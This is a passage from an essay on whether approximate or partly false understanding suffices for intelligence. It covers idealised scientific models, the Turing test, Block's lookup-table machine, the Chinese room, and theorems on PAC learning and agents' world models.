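which relates a gas's pressure p, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, with R as a constant. The law describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. No such gas exists, yet scientists use the law to understand real ones. For the air in a room, it is accurate to about one part in a thousand, though at 500 times normal pressure the error is more than 20 percent. Nor does Elgin regard idealisations as a temporary measure. Scientists expect to replace the present ones, she writes, but not to do without them.

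The simplest model of the tides, which goes back to Newton, is false in the same way. It assumes that a deep ocean covers the whole Earth and responds instantly to the Moon. The model explains why there are two tides a day and why the highest ones come around new and full Moon, when the effects of the Sun and Moon combine. But in the model, the Moon's pull raises the water only about half a metre, whereas the tide in Canada's Bay of Fundy can rise about 16 metres because the shape of the bay amplifies it.

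Many philosophers reply that scientists understand through such a model without believing its false parts. Hubert and Malfatti distinguish the accuracy of the model from the truth of what a scientist believes because of it. The oceanographer learns from the model that the Moon's uneven pull produces two tides a day, which is true. She knows that there are continents, so she ignores the heights the model gives for particular coasts. Kelp similarly replies that a scientist can know what the ideal gas law states, how closely real gases follow it and where it stops working, and that all of this knowledge is true.

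This reply works only for people who know which parts are false. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers argue that the theory gave chemists real understanding although it was wildly wrong. Hubert and Malfatti answer that a scientist can extract a truth from it, because a burning material does release something when it gives up electrons to oxygen. But they say she needs modern chemistry to do this, so a chemist who believed in phlogiston could not have separated the truth from the error. The engineer who has never heard of relativity is in the same position, since he doesn't know that his theory of time is false.

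Elgin argues from the growth of knowledge that a theory can give understanding without being wholly true. A future biologist may start with the crude belief that humans evolved from apes, then learn that humans and apes share an ancestor. Astronomers moved from Ptolemy's theory to Kepler's, then to Newton's, then to relativity. If only a wholly true theory could give understanding, and even today's best theories are partly false, experts would understand no more than beginners.

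Kelp replies that moving from one false theory to another can still bring someone closer to full knowledge of the phenomenon. The engineer with a false theory of time knows many truths about girders. This explains how he can understand bridges, but it means his understanding lies in those truths rather than in the theory. Elgin could answer that the false theory connects those truths, and Kelp himself thinks unconnected truths give little or no understanding.

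Kelp also argues that true beliefs are not enough for understanding. He imagines a biologist who carefully researches a phenomenon and a sect leader who makes up a theory of it to suit his own interests. By coincidence, they arrive at exactly the same beliefs. Under Kvanvig's account, they would understand the phenomenon equally well, but Kelp thinks the biologist understands it better because only her beliefs have any connection with it. The two would get the same marks on any exam about the phenomenon. But the sect leader would have believed whatever he made up, so an examiner could expect him to fail an exam on a different subject.

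Kvanvig's own example makes luck seem less damaging. A reader can correctly answer any question about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. Most books on the subject are wrong, but she happened to choose accurate ones. Kvanvig says that she understands the history without knowing it, because her beliefs are true only by luck. Kelp thinks she does know it. He compares her to a girl whose parent chooses a school for its attractive building. The school turns out to be the only local one that teaches evolution instead of creationism, and the girl can still learn facts about evolution there. Both philosophers therefore accept that the reader understands the history, but they disagree about whether she also knows it.

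Kelp objects to Elgin's view by imagining a brain in a vat with the same experiences and beliefs as an expert on some political event that never happened in the brain's world. Elgin says that understanding must be "grounded in fact", which seems to exclude the brain. Kelp's objection depends on interpreting that phrase through an earlier book of Elgin's, in which a theory is grounded if it fits a person's previous beliefs. Someone who takes the phrase at face value can avoid the objection and keep the rest of Elgin's view.

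Baumberger holds that a theory with false central claims can still give some understanding, but that a better fit with the facts improves understanding if everything else is equal. Suppose two astronomers have theories of the planets' motions that are equally easy to use and equally good at prediction, but the first puts the Earth at the centre and the second puts the Sun there. Baumberger thinks the second clearly understands the motions better. Morales Carbonell suggests that truth may be required for many tasks but not for understanding in general. The sailor needs true beliefs about the depth of the water, but she can get them from a rule that is only roughly right.

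### One threshold for each purpose

If the context sets the threshold, the tides alone need several:

| | School quiz | Crossing the sandbar | Planning a barrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Sailor | Enough | Enough | Not enough |
| Oceanographer | Enough | Perhaps not enough | Enough |

A single threshold set at the highest level would not cover every purpose, because different purposes require different knowledge. An oceanographer who doesn't know the local coast could run a boat aground, even after passing a test that looks harder than the sailor's.

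Morales Carbonell surveys four kinds of view about when partial understanding counts as understanding: a single threshold applies everywhere, the threshold moves with the context, the criteria themselves change with the context, or the verdict depends on the situation of the person judging. He proposes that the criteria depend on both the task and who is judging, and he thinks it is unrealistic to expect one specification to suit every context. For example, one task may need only accurate judgements, while another also needs them to fit together. If he is right, there is no common scale on which to set a threshold for general intelligence.

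A standard of "most human tasks" could mean two things. It could mean the tasks that most people do, which sets a low standard for most subjects, since many adults would explain the tides little better than the child. It could also mean most of the tasks that anyone does, including the sailor's work and the oceanographer's. Either way, each task still needs its own threshold. "Most" only specifies how many tasks a system has to pass, so a system that passed 90 percent could still fail at the one job its owner needed.

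A broad purpose can justify a single verdict on a person's understanding of many subjects. Someone hiring a lone keeper for a remote lighthouse needs a person who can cook, repair an engine, treat a wound and read a tide table. Kelp's definition can be extended to this case by letting the context set tasks in many subjects, so that the keeper qualifies if she understands each subject well enough for her work. But the verdict is about her fitness for the lighthouse rather than her general intelligence, because a school hiring a teacher would need different skills.

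Someone could defend a more general threshold by comparing it to a school-leaving certificate. Employers use certificates to choose people for jobs the exams never tested, which saves them from setting their own exams. This works to the extent that people who do well in the tested subjects also tend to learn other things well. A single threshold for general intelligence needs the same kind of evidence, that systems above it usually succeed at tasks outside the test, and the phrase "most human tasks" doesn't provide that evidence.

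## Whether equal performance means equal understanding

Two pupils can earn the same school-leaving certificate even if one understood the subjects and the other memorised past papers. Anyone who calls them equivalent should say which questions both could answer. Some philosophers argue that two systems could give the same answer to every question even if only one understood anything.

### An approximation and its range

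Two systems are equivalent only within a tolerance and over a range of inputs, which mathematicians call a domain. Take f(x) = sin x, a wave that rises and falls forever between −1 and 1. Near zero, a much simpler formula follows it closely:

g(x) = x − x³/6.

This is a Taylor polynomial, which mathematicians build by matching a function's value, slope and so on at a single point.

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 | Difference |
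|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47943 | 0.47917 | 0.00026 |
| 1 | 0.84147 | 0.83333 | 0.00814 |
| 2 | 0.90930 | 0.66667 | 0.24263 |
| 3 | 0.14112 | −1.50000 | 1.64112 |

The polynomial x − x³/6 differs from sin x by about 0.0003 at x = 0.5, which few users would notice, but at x = 3 it has the wrong sign. The error is never more than |x|⁵/120, so with a tolerance of 0.001 the two functions are equivalent for x between about −0.65 and 0.65. A tolerance a hundred times looser extends that range only to about 1.64 on either side. Adding terms helps more, and the next two cut the error at x = 3 from 1.64 to 0.05. But every such polynomial eventually grows without bound, while the sine wave keeps oscillating between −1 and 1.

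Small differences can also add up across comparisons. If a company approves each version of a system because it closely matches the previous one, the latest version could still be very different from the one the company originally tested.

### Exact AGI and approximate AGI

Thane Ruthenis applied the Taylor comparison to AI in the comments on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis gave about a 20 percent chance that language models would transform the world or wipe out humanity, but was surer than ever that they would not become AGIs. In this view, humans use a "correct" algorithm for general intelligence, and other systems can approximate it as a polynomial approximates a function. An approximation might need far more computing power than the correct algorithm. It might be a genius at one problem and worse than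 a toddler at another, or be unable to enter a new field without a real general intelligence to guide it. It might also pursue a plan coherently for a thousand years but degenerate into noise after a hundred thousand.

Another commenter, niplav, asked why anyone would define AGI by its internals instead of its capabilities. To niplav, the important question was whether an AI could cause human extinction and then keep itself going, so any software that could cause extinction despite human resistance was similar enough to an AGI to count as one. Someone replied that a flight-control program steering an asteroid into the Earth would meet this condition. The example shows that a single effect, however large, is a poor test of generality, but it isn't an objection to a threshold that requires good performance on many tasks.

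niplav also doubted that there is one correct algorithm to approximate, and suspected that there are many ways of thinking that differ along many dimensions. This is a real weakness in the analogy. Mathematicians can define the sine function without mentioning polynomials, but nobody has a comparable definition of general intelligence that humans meet exactly. The ideal agent AIXI has a better claim to be the exact version, and humans are only a rough approximation to it.

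Still, every difference on Ruthenis's list would eventually show up in what a system did. Calling a system only an approximation is therefore largely a claim about its range, and that should interest someone who cares only about effects. Nobody can run a test that lasts a thousand years, but people who know how a system works may be able to predict where it will fail, just as a mathematician who sees that g is a cubic knows that it must diverge from the sine wave somewhere. Ruthenis made one such prediction about time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI systems can complete. If language models are acquiring the same general skills as humans, their horizons may start to grow faster than exponentially. If they are only approximating those skills, their horizons may stay on the current exponential trend for as long as developers keep scaling up the inputs.

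Another reply in the thread was that some approximations can become the real thing, or build it. Human decisions are noisy, but people can reach almost any precision they like in mathematics and engineering. A student with a pencil can keep adding terms to the polynomial until she has the sine of 3 to 20 decimal places. An AI that could extend its own range like this would not be limited to the range it had when tested. It would need a way to tell how large its errors were, as the student can from the size of the next term.

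### Judging by conversation

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two conversations, as subtraction does for two numbers. Two good answers to the same question may have hardly a word in common.

Turing's test avoids this problem by using a judge. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?" and considers settling it by how people ordinarily use the words. Turing thought it absurd to decide the question by what amounts to an opinion poll, so he replaced it with another. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The domain is everything the judge could type in the time allowed, and the tolerance is any difference the judge fails to notice.

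Turing treated passing his test as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so a machine might also think in its own way and fail to pass for a man. The case for sufficiency is that people judge one another by the same standard, since nobody can look into a colleague's mind and we take sensible conversation as evidence that she has one. Claims that the language models of 2026 already have human-level intelligence rest on the same reasoning, but critics dispute those claims.

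Whether a machine passes the Turing test depends on how easily the judge is fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, the program responded with a question about what else came to mind when she thought of her father. The program fits into about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block therefore improved the test before criticizing it. He removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

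### A table of every conversation

Block then described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the second person's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that starts with all three lines and prints the fourth. It can keep this up for the full hour, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, two systems could match in everything they did and would have done, even though only one was intelligent.

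He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so the man's excellent moves are not evidence that he is good at chess.

The table would be absurdly large. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1000, or about 10^1431, possible texts of 1,000 characters (roughly a minute of fast speech). The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of those texts are gibberish, but Block roughly estimates that there are 10^1500 possible meaningful conversations an hour long.

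Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long such a machine could last. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, because much of English is predictable. A conversation then carries β = 16.7 bits a second, and the number of possible conversations lasting t seconds is 2^(βt). A memory with room for N of them runs out after

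t = (log₂ N)/β seconds.

Shieber generously assumes that the table needs only one bit for each conversation. He imagines a memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube a Planck length (about 10^−35 metres) wide. It would hold about 2^610 bits, enough for a test of about 37 seconds. A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds, because each extra second of conversation makes the table about 100,000 times larger.

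Even 37 seconds is too high a limit, because a signal can't cross the universe in time to fetch a reply. Allowing for the speed of light reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. Some work on quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, which would reduce the limit to about 18 seconds. A memory with a one-mile radius, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would be enough for a test of 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes in his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a test this short is not a Turing test.

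Block had already answered the objection that his machine, a lookup table of responses, could never be built. He thinks a definition of intelligence that includes the machine is wrong even if nobody could ever build it, just as a definition of life that accidentally included paper clips would be wrong. This is a good reply to someone defining a word, but a person facing a real machine wants to know what to infer from its answers, and she can rule out a lookup table after the first minute. Shieber argues that a conversation can therefore provide strong statistical evidence, though not logical proof, of the extra conditions that critics say intelligence requires.

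A machine that passes a long test has to work out its replies from something far smaller than the table. At Shieber's rate, an hour of conversation carries 60,000 bits, so there are about 10^18,000 possible conversations. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds only 1.6 × 10^13 bits. It can handle an enormous number of conversations that nobody wrote down only by using patterns that the conversations share. Using a few principles to deal with many new cases is at least part of what people mean by understanding.

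Compression alone doesn't prove understanding, though. Weizenbaum's program is extremely small, and Block suggests that a modest table combined with similar tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed also requiring an intelligent system to avoid an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because the condition concerns how the system works inside. He also thought the condition was hard to state properly. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify as intelligent, since our brains may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, an economical version of Block's machine might qualify.

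Block seems right that identical behaviour would not logically guarantee intelligence. For machines that people can build, though, a long and varied test still rules out the clearest examples of behaviour without intelligence. A machine that passes could be using useful general principles or a large collection of tricks, and researchers can investigate which by looking inside it.

### The same causes inside

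Functionalism holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, just as a doorstop is whatever holds a door open. The role includes the state's effects on other mental states as well as on behaviour. For example, a woman who wants an ice cream will reach for the cone in front of her only if she believes it contains ice cream and not axle grease. The behaviour her desire produces depends on what she believes, so the desire can't be defined without mentioning her beliefs.

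Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes a version of functionalism in which a mental state is a state in a "machine table". The table lists what a system does in each state when it receives each input, and which state it enters next. Suppose two machines each have a lamp that should be on whenever the number of coins inserted is odd. The first has two internal states, and each coin switches it from one to the other. The second counts the coins and checks whether the total is odd. The lamps behave identically, but the machines have different tables, because the first returns to its original state after two coins while the second enters a new state with each coin.

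These machines have behavioural equivalence, which is the matching of outputs defined above. Philosophers often reserve the term "functional equivalence" for a stronger relation, in which two systems also have the same internal causal organisation. In that sense A and B are equivalent if there is a way of pairing their states, h, such that for every state s and input x

h(next_A(s, x)) = next_B(h(s), x)

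and the paired states produce the same output. Systems with the same organisation will always behave alike if they start in paired states, but systems that behave alike may be organised differently. The difference can matter later. If the second machine's counter jams at 999, its lamp will stay on at the thousandth coin, when it should go off.

A functionalist can agree with Block that the giant table has no intelligence, because its internal states are related to each other differently from a person's. But she has to choose how much detail to use in describing those states. If she describes them down to individual atoms, no two people have the same organisation. If she looks only at the conversation so far and the next reply, the giant table may have the same organisation as Aunt Bertha. A claim that two systems have the same organisation therefore needs to specify a level of detail, just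 as a claim that they are equivalent needs to specify a domain.

An AI also doesn't need to be organised like a human mind to be intelligent. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds make inferences by quite different methods from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. His argument rules out some ways of producing intelligent behaviour but doesn't require any particular one.

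### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that running a program is not enough for understanding, however the program is organised. He imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules to match symbols by their shapes and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, but he still doesn't understand any of the Chinese.

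Searle says that he understands French less well than English and German less well than French, but that the computer's understanding of Chinese "is zero". If he is right, it would be a mistake to measure how far a system is from full understanding, because better answers would never bring it any closer.

The most common response is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, with its rule book and its records, might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still have no idea which symbol meant "hamburger".

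The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a better version of this response, called the virtual mind reply. If the room were asked "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", its Chinese answers would not describe Searle or draw on his memories and opinions. The same room could also run a program that answers in Korean and denies knowing any Chinese. If running a program creates an understanding mind, that mind would be neither Searle nor the room. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is therefore no evidence against such a mind, just as his neurons' inability to understand English is no evidence that he can't.

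Searle accuses his critics of assuming what they need to prove, since good answers don't show that anything in the Chinese room understands. That is fair, but his own argument moves from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands", and the story doesn't justify that step. Picturing one man with a rule book may also mislead us. A language model that uses a trillion parameters for each word performs roughly two trillion calculations to produce it. At one calculation a second, Searle would need more than 60,000 years per word. The slowness doesn't refute him, but it is a reason to distrust strong intuitions about whether such a process could amount to understanding.

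Other critics would put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols were connected to the things they represent. Searle points out that this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, and that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Others suggest a program that copies every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagines replacing the neurons with water pipes and valves, which he opens and closes according to the rule book, and says that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, the program copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding.

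Simulating some things, unlike simulating rain, produces the real thing. A computer that simulates someone adding two numbers gets the actual sum, and a chess program can win an actual game. If understanding is like addition in this respect, simulating it in enough detail would produce it. Functionalists think it is, while Searle thinks they mistake the pattern of the brain's activity for what causes understanding.

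The Chinese room argument, whether or not it succeeds, is compatible with a system reaching a capability threshold. Searle assumes that the answers in his thought experiment are as good as a native speaker's, and denies only that equally good answers mean equal understanding.

### Conscious experience

The feeling of understanding a sentence is partly a conscious experience, and people sometimes mean that a machine lacks this experience when they say it doesn't "really" understand. Thirty years after his 1980 paper, Searle described its argument as showing that running a program is not enough for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift from understanding to consciousness. A program might understand Chinese without feeling anything, and a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

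Searle considered it an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry from the brain's could be conscious, like the question of whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. But he insisted that a program could not be conscious merely because it was the right program.

Block's best-known example concerns organisation as well as behaviour. In it, everyone in China has a telephone and a list of numbers to call when it rings. The lists are arranged so that the calls follow the same pattern as the signals between neurons in someone who is in pain. Functionalism seems to imply that the country as a whole would be in pain, even if every citizen felt fine. Block finds this hard to believe. He allows that some systems run by people following rules could be intelligent, so his main doubt is whether they would feel anything.

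The philosopher William Lycan replied that intuition is a poor guide here. A person shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing in someone's brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it just as absurd that they added up to an experience. Block accepts that this weakens the intuition, so he changed the example to have one tiny person do the whole job by consulting a table, with no crowd to distract from the whole.

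Neither side has an experiment that would settle the dispute, because a system with the right outputs would also give the right answers to questions about its feelings. A hospital can check whether an AI translates patients' notes accurately without knowing whether the AI feels anything, but the translations would be very little help in finding out whether it can suffer.

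## What theorems say about competence and approximate models

Whether approximate understanding is enough for a given level of capability is partly a mathematical question. Some theorems show how well a learner can do with limited evidence, and others show that a competent agent must have at least a rough model of its surroundings. Sceptics have also argued mathematically that no machine could learn what it would need. All these results depend on assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about whether those assumptions fit real systems.

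### Learning from examples

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of successful learning that allows for some error. Researchers call it "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

Suppose a forager wants to learn which mushrooms in a wood are poisonous. She considers a finite set H of possible rules based on colour, smell, gill shape and similar features. One of these rules is correct. An expert picks m mushrooms at random from the wood and tells her which are poisonous, and she adopts any rule in H that fits all m examples. She wants a rule that is wrong about at most a share ε of the wood's mushrooms, and she accepts a small probability δ that an unlucky sample will give her a worse rule.

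A rule with an error rate above ε has less than a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting all m examples, which is less than e^(−εm). There are |H| rules, so the chance that any bad rule fits is less than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

If each rule takes 100 bits to write down, there are 2^100 possible rules, or about 10^30. With δ at 0.01, the forager needs 1,479 examples for a 5 percent error rate and 7,392 for 1 percent. So few are enough because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

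This result supports the sufficiency claim. The forager can get her error rate within any tolerance above zero without being sure that she has the right rule. The bound never guarantees zero error, because the number of examples required, m, grows without limit as the tolerance, ε, shrinks toward zero. The forager can also learn a good rule when no rule in H is exactly right. With 14,923 examples, she can be 99 percent confident that every rule's error rate on the examples is within 5 percentage points of its true rate, so she can pick a rule that is nearly as good as the best one in H.

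The guarantee is weaker than functional adequacy, however, because it limits how often she is wrong overall, not which mushrooms she gets wrong. A 1 percent error rate could mean that she is always wrong about one deadly species that makes up 1 percent of the mushrooms in the wood. The guarantee also holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the examples. In another wood, where the deadly species makes up half the mushrooms, the same rule would be wrong half the time.

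The bound also covers only the number of examples, not the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. A computer checking a billion rules a second would need about 40 trillion years to check all 2^100 rules.

### Whether a controller has to be a model

A forager only has to predict, but most agents also have to act. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem about regulators, devices such as thermostats that keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. They claimed in the title that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

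The theorem itself is narrower. Conant and Ashby measured unsteadiness by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem as covering only the simplest of the regulators that minimise this entropy, and as assuming that they know the system's state perfectly. Such a regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, meaning a simplified copy that may treat several of its states as one.

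The copy can be so simple that it is useless. Suppose a shopkeeper keeps his stock dry by leaving an awning out all year. The stock is always dry, so the entropy of the outcome is zero, and no regulator could be simpler. Under the theorem, the awning counts as an image of the weather, although its position is the same in rain and sunshine and so can't be used to tell them apart. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

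*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adapts the original theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. It shows that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. These beliefs are part of an optional interpretation, and they may be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret an awning as permanently believing that it might rain.

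The internal model principle, from control engineering, is a more definite result. A car's cruise control has to hold its speed on hills of unknown steepness. If it reacts only to the current error, the car will settle slightly below the target speed on a steady climb. To remove the error completely, the controller also has to add up past errors, and the running total acts as a model of a constant backward pull. If the pull rose and fell regularly, the controller would need a component that oscillated at the same frequency. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists further conditions for nonlinear systems, including a kind of stability.

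The cruise control models the pull of the hill and nothing else about the road. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the same standard to AI. An agent uses a world model to predict the results of its actions, and the model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. The world model of an agent with many purposes would presumably have to capture more.

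### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that have to keep making good decisions when their environment changes. It measures performance by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. The paper proves that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what, and that the model is exact if the agent has zero regret.

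For example, a sailor may know that a storm usually follows when the barometer falls. This is enough until a child breaks the barometer. To make good decisions both before and after, she has to know that air pressure moves the needle and that the needle doesn't affect the weather. The converse, that someone with an accurate enough causal model can use it to find low-regret decisions, was already known.

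In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The true model of this environment is the list of probabilities P_ss′(a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

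A goal may have several steps, and the number of steps is its depth. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ (a different δ from the one in PAC learning) if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An outsider who sees only the agent's choices can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

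|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √[2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

To see how this works, imagine a warehouse robot that tries to climb a slippery ramp and reaches the top on 30 percent of its tries. An investigator doesn't know this figure and can't look inside the robot. She gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the green button, then try the ramp 10 times and reach the top at most k times;
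- press the red button, then try the ramp 10 times and reach the top more than k times.

The robot commits itself when it presses a button, so a competent robot will press the one with the better chance. The investigator starts with a low k and raises it one step at a time.

| k | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
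| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect robot switches from red to green when k reaches 3. The investigator divides 3 by the 10 tries and gets 30 percent, having seen only which button the robot pressed. She can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

The investigator gets a less precise estimate from a less competent robot. If the robot's failure rate is 40 percent, it may already press green when k is 2, because a 38 percent chance of success is still more than 60 percent of the 62 percent chance it could have had. The investigator would then estimate 20 percent.

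Longer goals reduce the error. Each try adds two steps to the goal, getting to the ramp and then getting the required outcome, and pressing the button adds one more. Ten tries therefore make a goal of depth 21, and 100 tries make one of depth 201. These are the largest errors the bound allows when the true probability is 0.3:

| Goal depth | Failure rate of 10% | Failure rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
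| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

A robot with only a tenth of the best possible success rate on the long goals reveals the probability about as precisely as a good robot does on the short ones.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them, but the procedure still worked. The agents planned with explicit models they had learned, which the procedure could not access. The experiment was therefore a fair test of whether the procedure could recover a model, but it did not test whether an agent built without an explicit model would acquire one.

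The theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses one. A counterpart to Block's giant table of conversations could list the right button for every goal. The investigator could recover the ramp's probability from that table just as well as from a robot that thought about ramps. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a lookup table understands anything.

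The theorem also shows that competence requires a model, whereas the sufficiency claim is that an approximate model is enough for competence. Suppose the same robot plans perfectly but believes that it reaches the top on 28 percent of its tries, when the true rate is 30 percent. With 10 tries, it still switches to green when k is 3, so it makes the same choice as a perfectly informed robot for every value of k. With 100 tries, the informed robot switches at 30 and the mistaken one at 28. When k is 28, the mistaken robot has a 38 percent chance of success when it could have had 62 percent. The approximate model is therefore enough for the short goals but lowers the robot's chance of success on some of the long ones.

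### Rare events, immediate goals and hidden states

An agent can meet the theorem's standard without knowing about rare events. Suppose the robot falls off the ramp once in every thousand tries. For a failure rate of 10 percent and a depth of 201, the bound allows an error of 0.0033, more than three times the true probability, so the theorem does not require the robot to know that it can fall. This is a serious gap if the fall would destroy the robot or injure someone below.

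Agents that care only about the next step may not need a model at all. If two slot machines are equally likely to pay out, a gambler who always plays the left one chooses perfectly, whether the machines pay out 1 percent of the time or 99 percent, so nobody can learn the odds by watching her. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even partial information about the probabilities from an agent's perfect performance on one-step goals alone.

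They also assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that choose at random, he requires a failure rate below 50 percent, because a robot could meet a 50 percent standard without knowing anything about the ramp by tossing a coin to decide which button to press. The two chances always add up to 100 percent, so the coin would give it a 50 percent chance of success, which is at least half of the best possible chance. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. With a failure rate of 10 percent and 100 tries, the largest possible error rises from 0.05 to about 0.07.

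Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The investigator could ask the robot to choose between reaching the top once and failing several times in a row. At a 30 percent chance of success per attempt, the chance of three straight failures is 0.7³, or 34 percent, so a perfect robot prefers them to a single success. The chance of four is 24 percent, so it prefers the success. From these two choices alone, the investigator can infer that the robot's chance of reaching the top is between 27.5 and 31.8 percent.

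Cifuentes's result for hidden states is less useful than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true states, even if the agent can't tell them apart. There is no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has made all its tries. It only has to know which outcome is more likely, and it may achieve a goal without finding out that it has. If the goals instead refer to what the agent can observe, the procedure can fail. If every state looks the same, for example, an agent could be perfect without knowing anything about the states. Cifuentes adds that penalising slowness might make the theorem false. Real agents usually have deadlines and goals they can check, so it is unclear how much they would have to know about hidden states.

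### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, since their theorem implies that the agent must contain such a model. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that learning human behaviour is practically impossible. They claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude in their abstract that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

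They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample examples of situations and how people behaved in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than a program that chooses at random:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in s. The margin ε(n) may shrink as descriptions of the situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed inverse power of their length n. This requirement is so weak that if nobody can meet it efficiently, even a poor approximation of human behaviour is out of reach.

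The proof relates Ingenia's problem to another that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, a solver sees strings of digits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to work out which. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, the solver could run it on the strings and check whether the resulting program beat a coin toss. The method would then solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

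Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues is flawed because its strings need not have anything to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples from human behaviour, but their formal proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. That includes labels produced by cryptographic functions, which are designed to be hard to predict. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still fail on these labels. The proof shows that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, which was already well known from Valiant's work.

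Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work if "human-like cognition" were replaced with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even imply that no machine could learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Sudoku has the same gap between general and particular cases. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving puzzles of every size, but people routinely solve the ones in newspapers.

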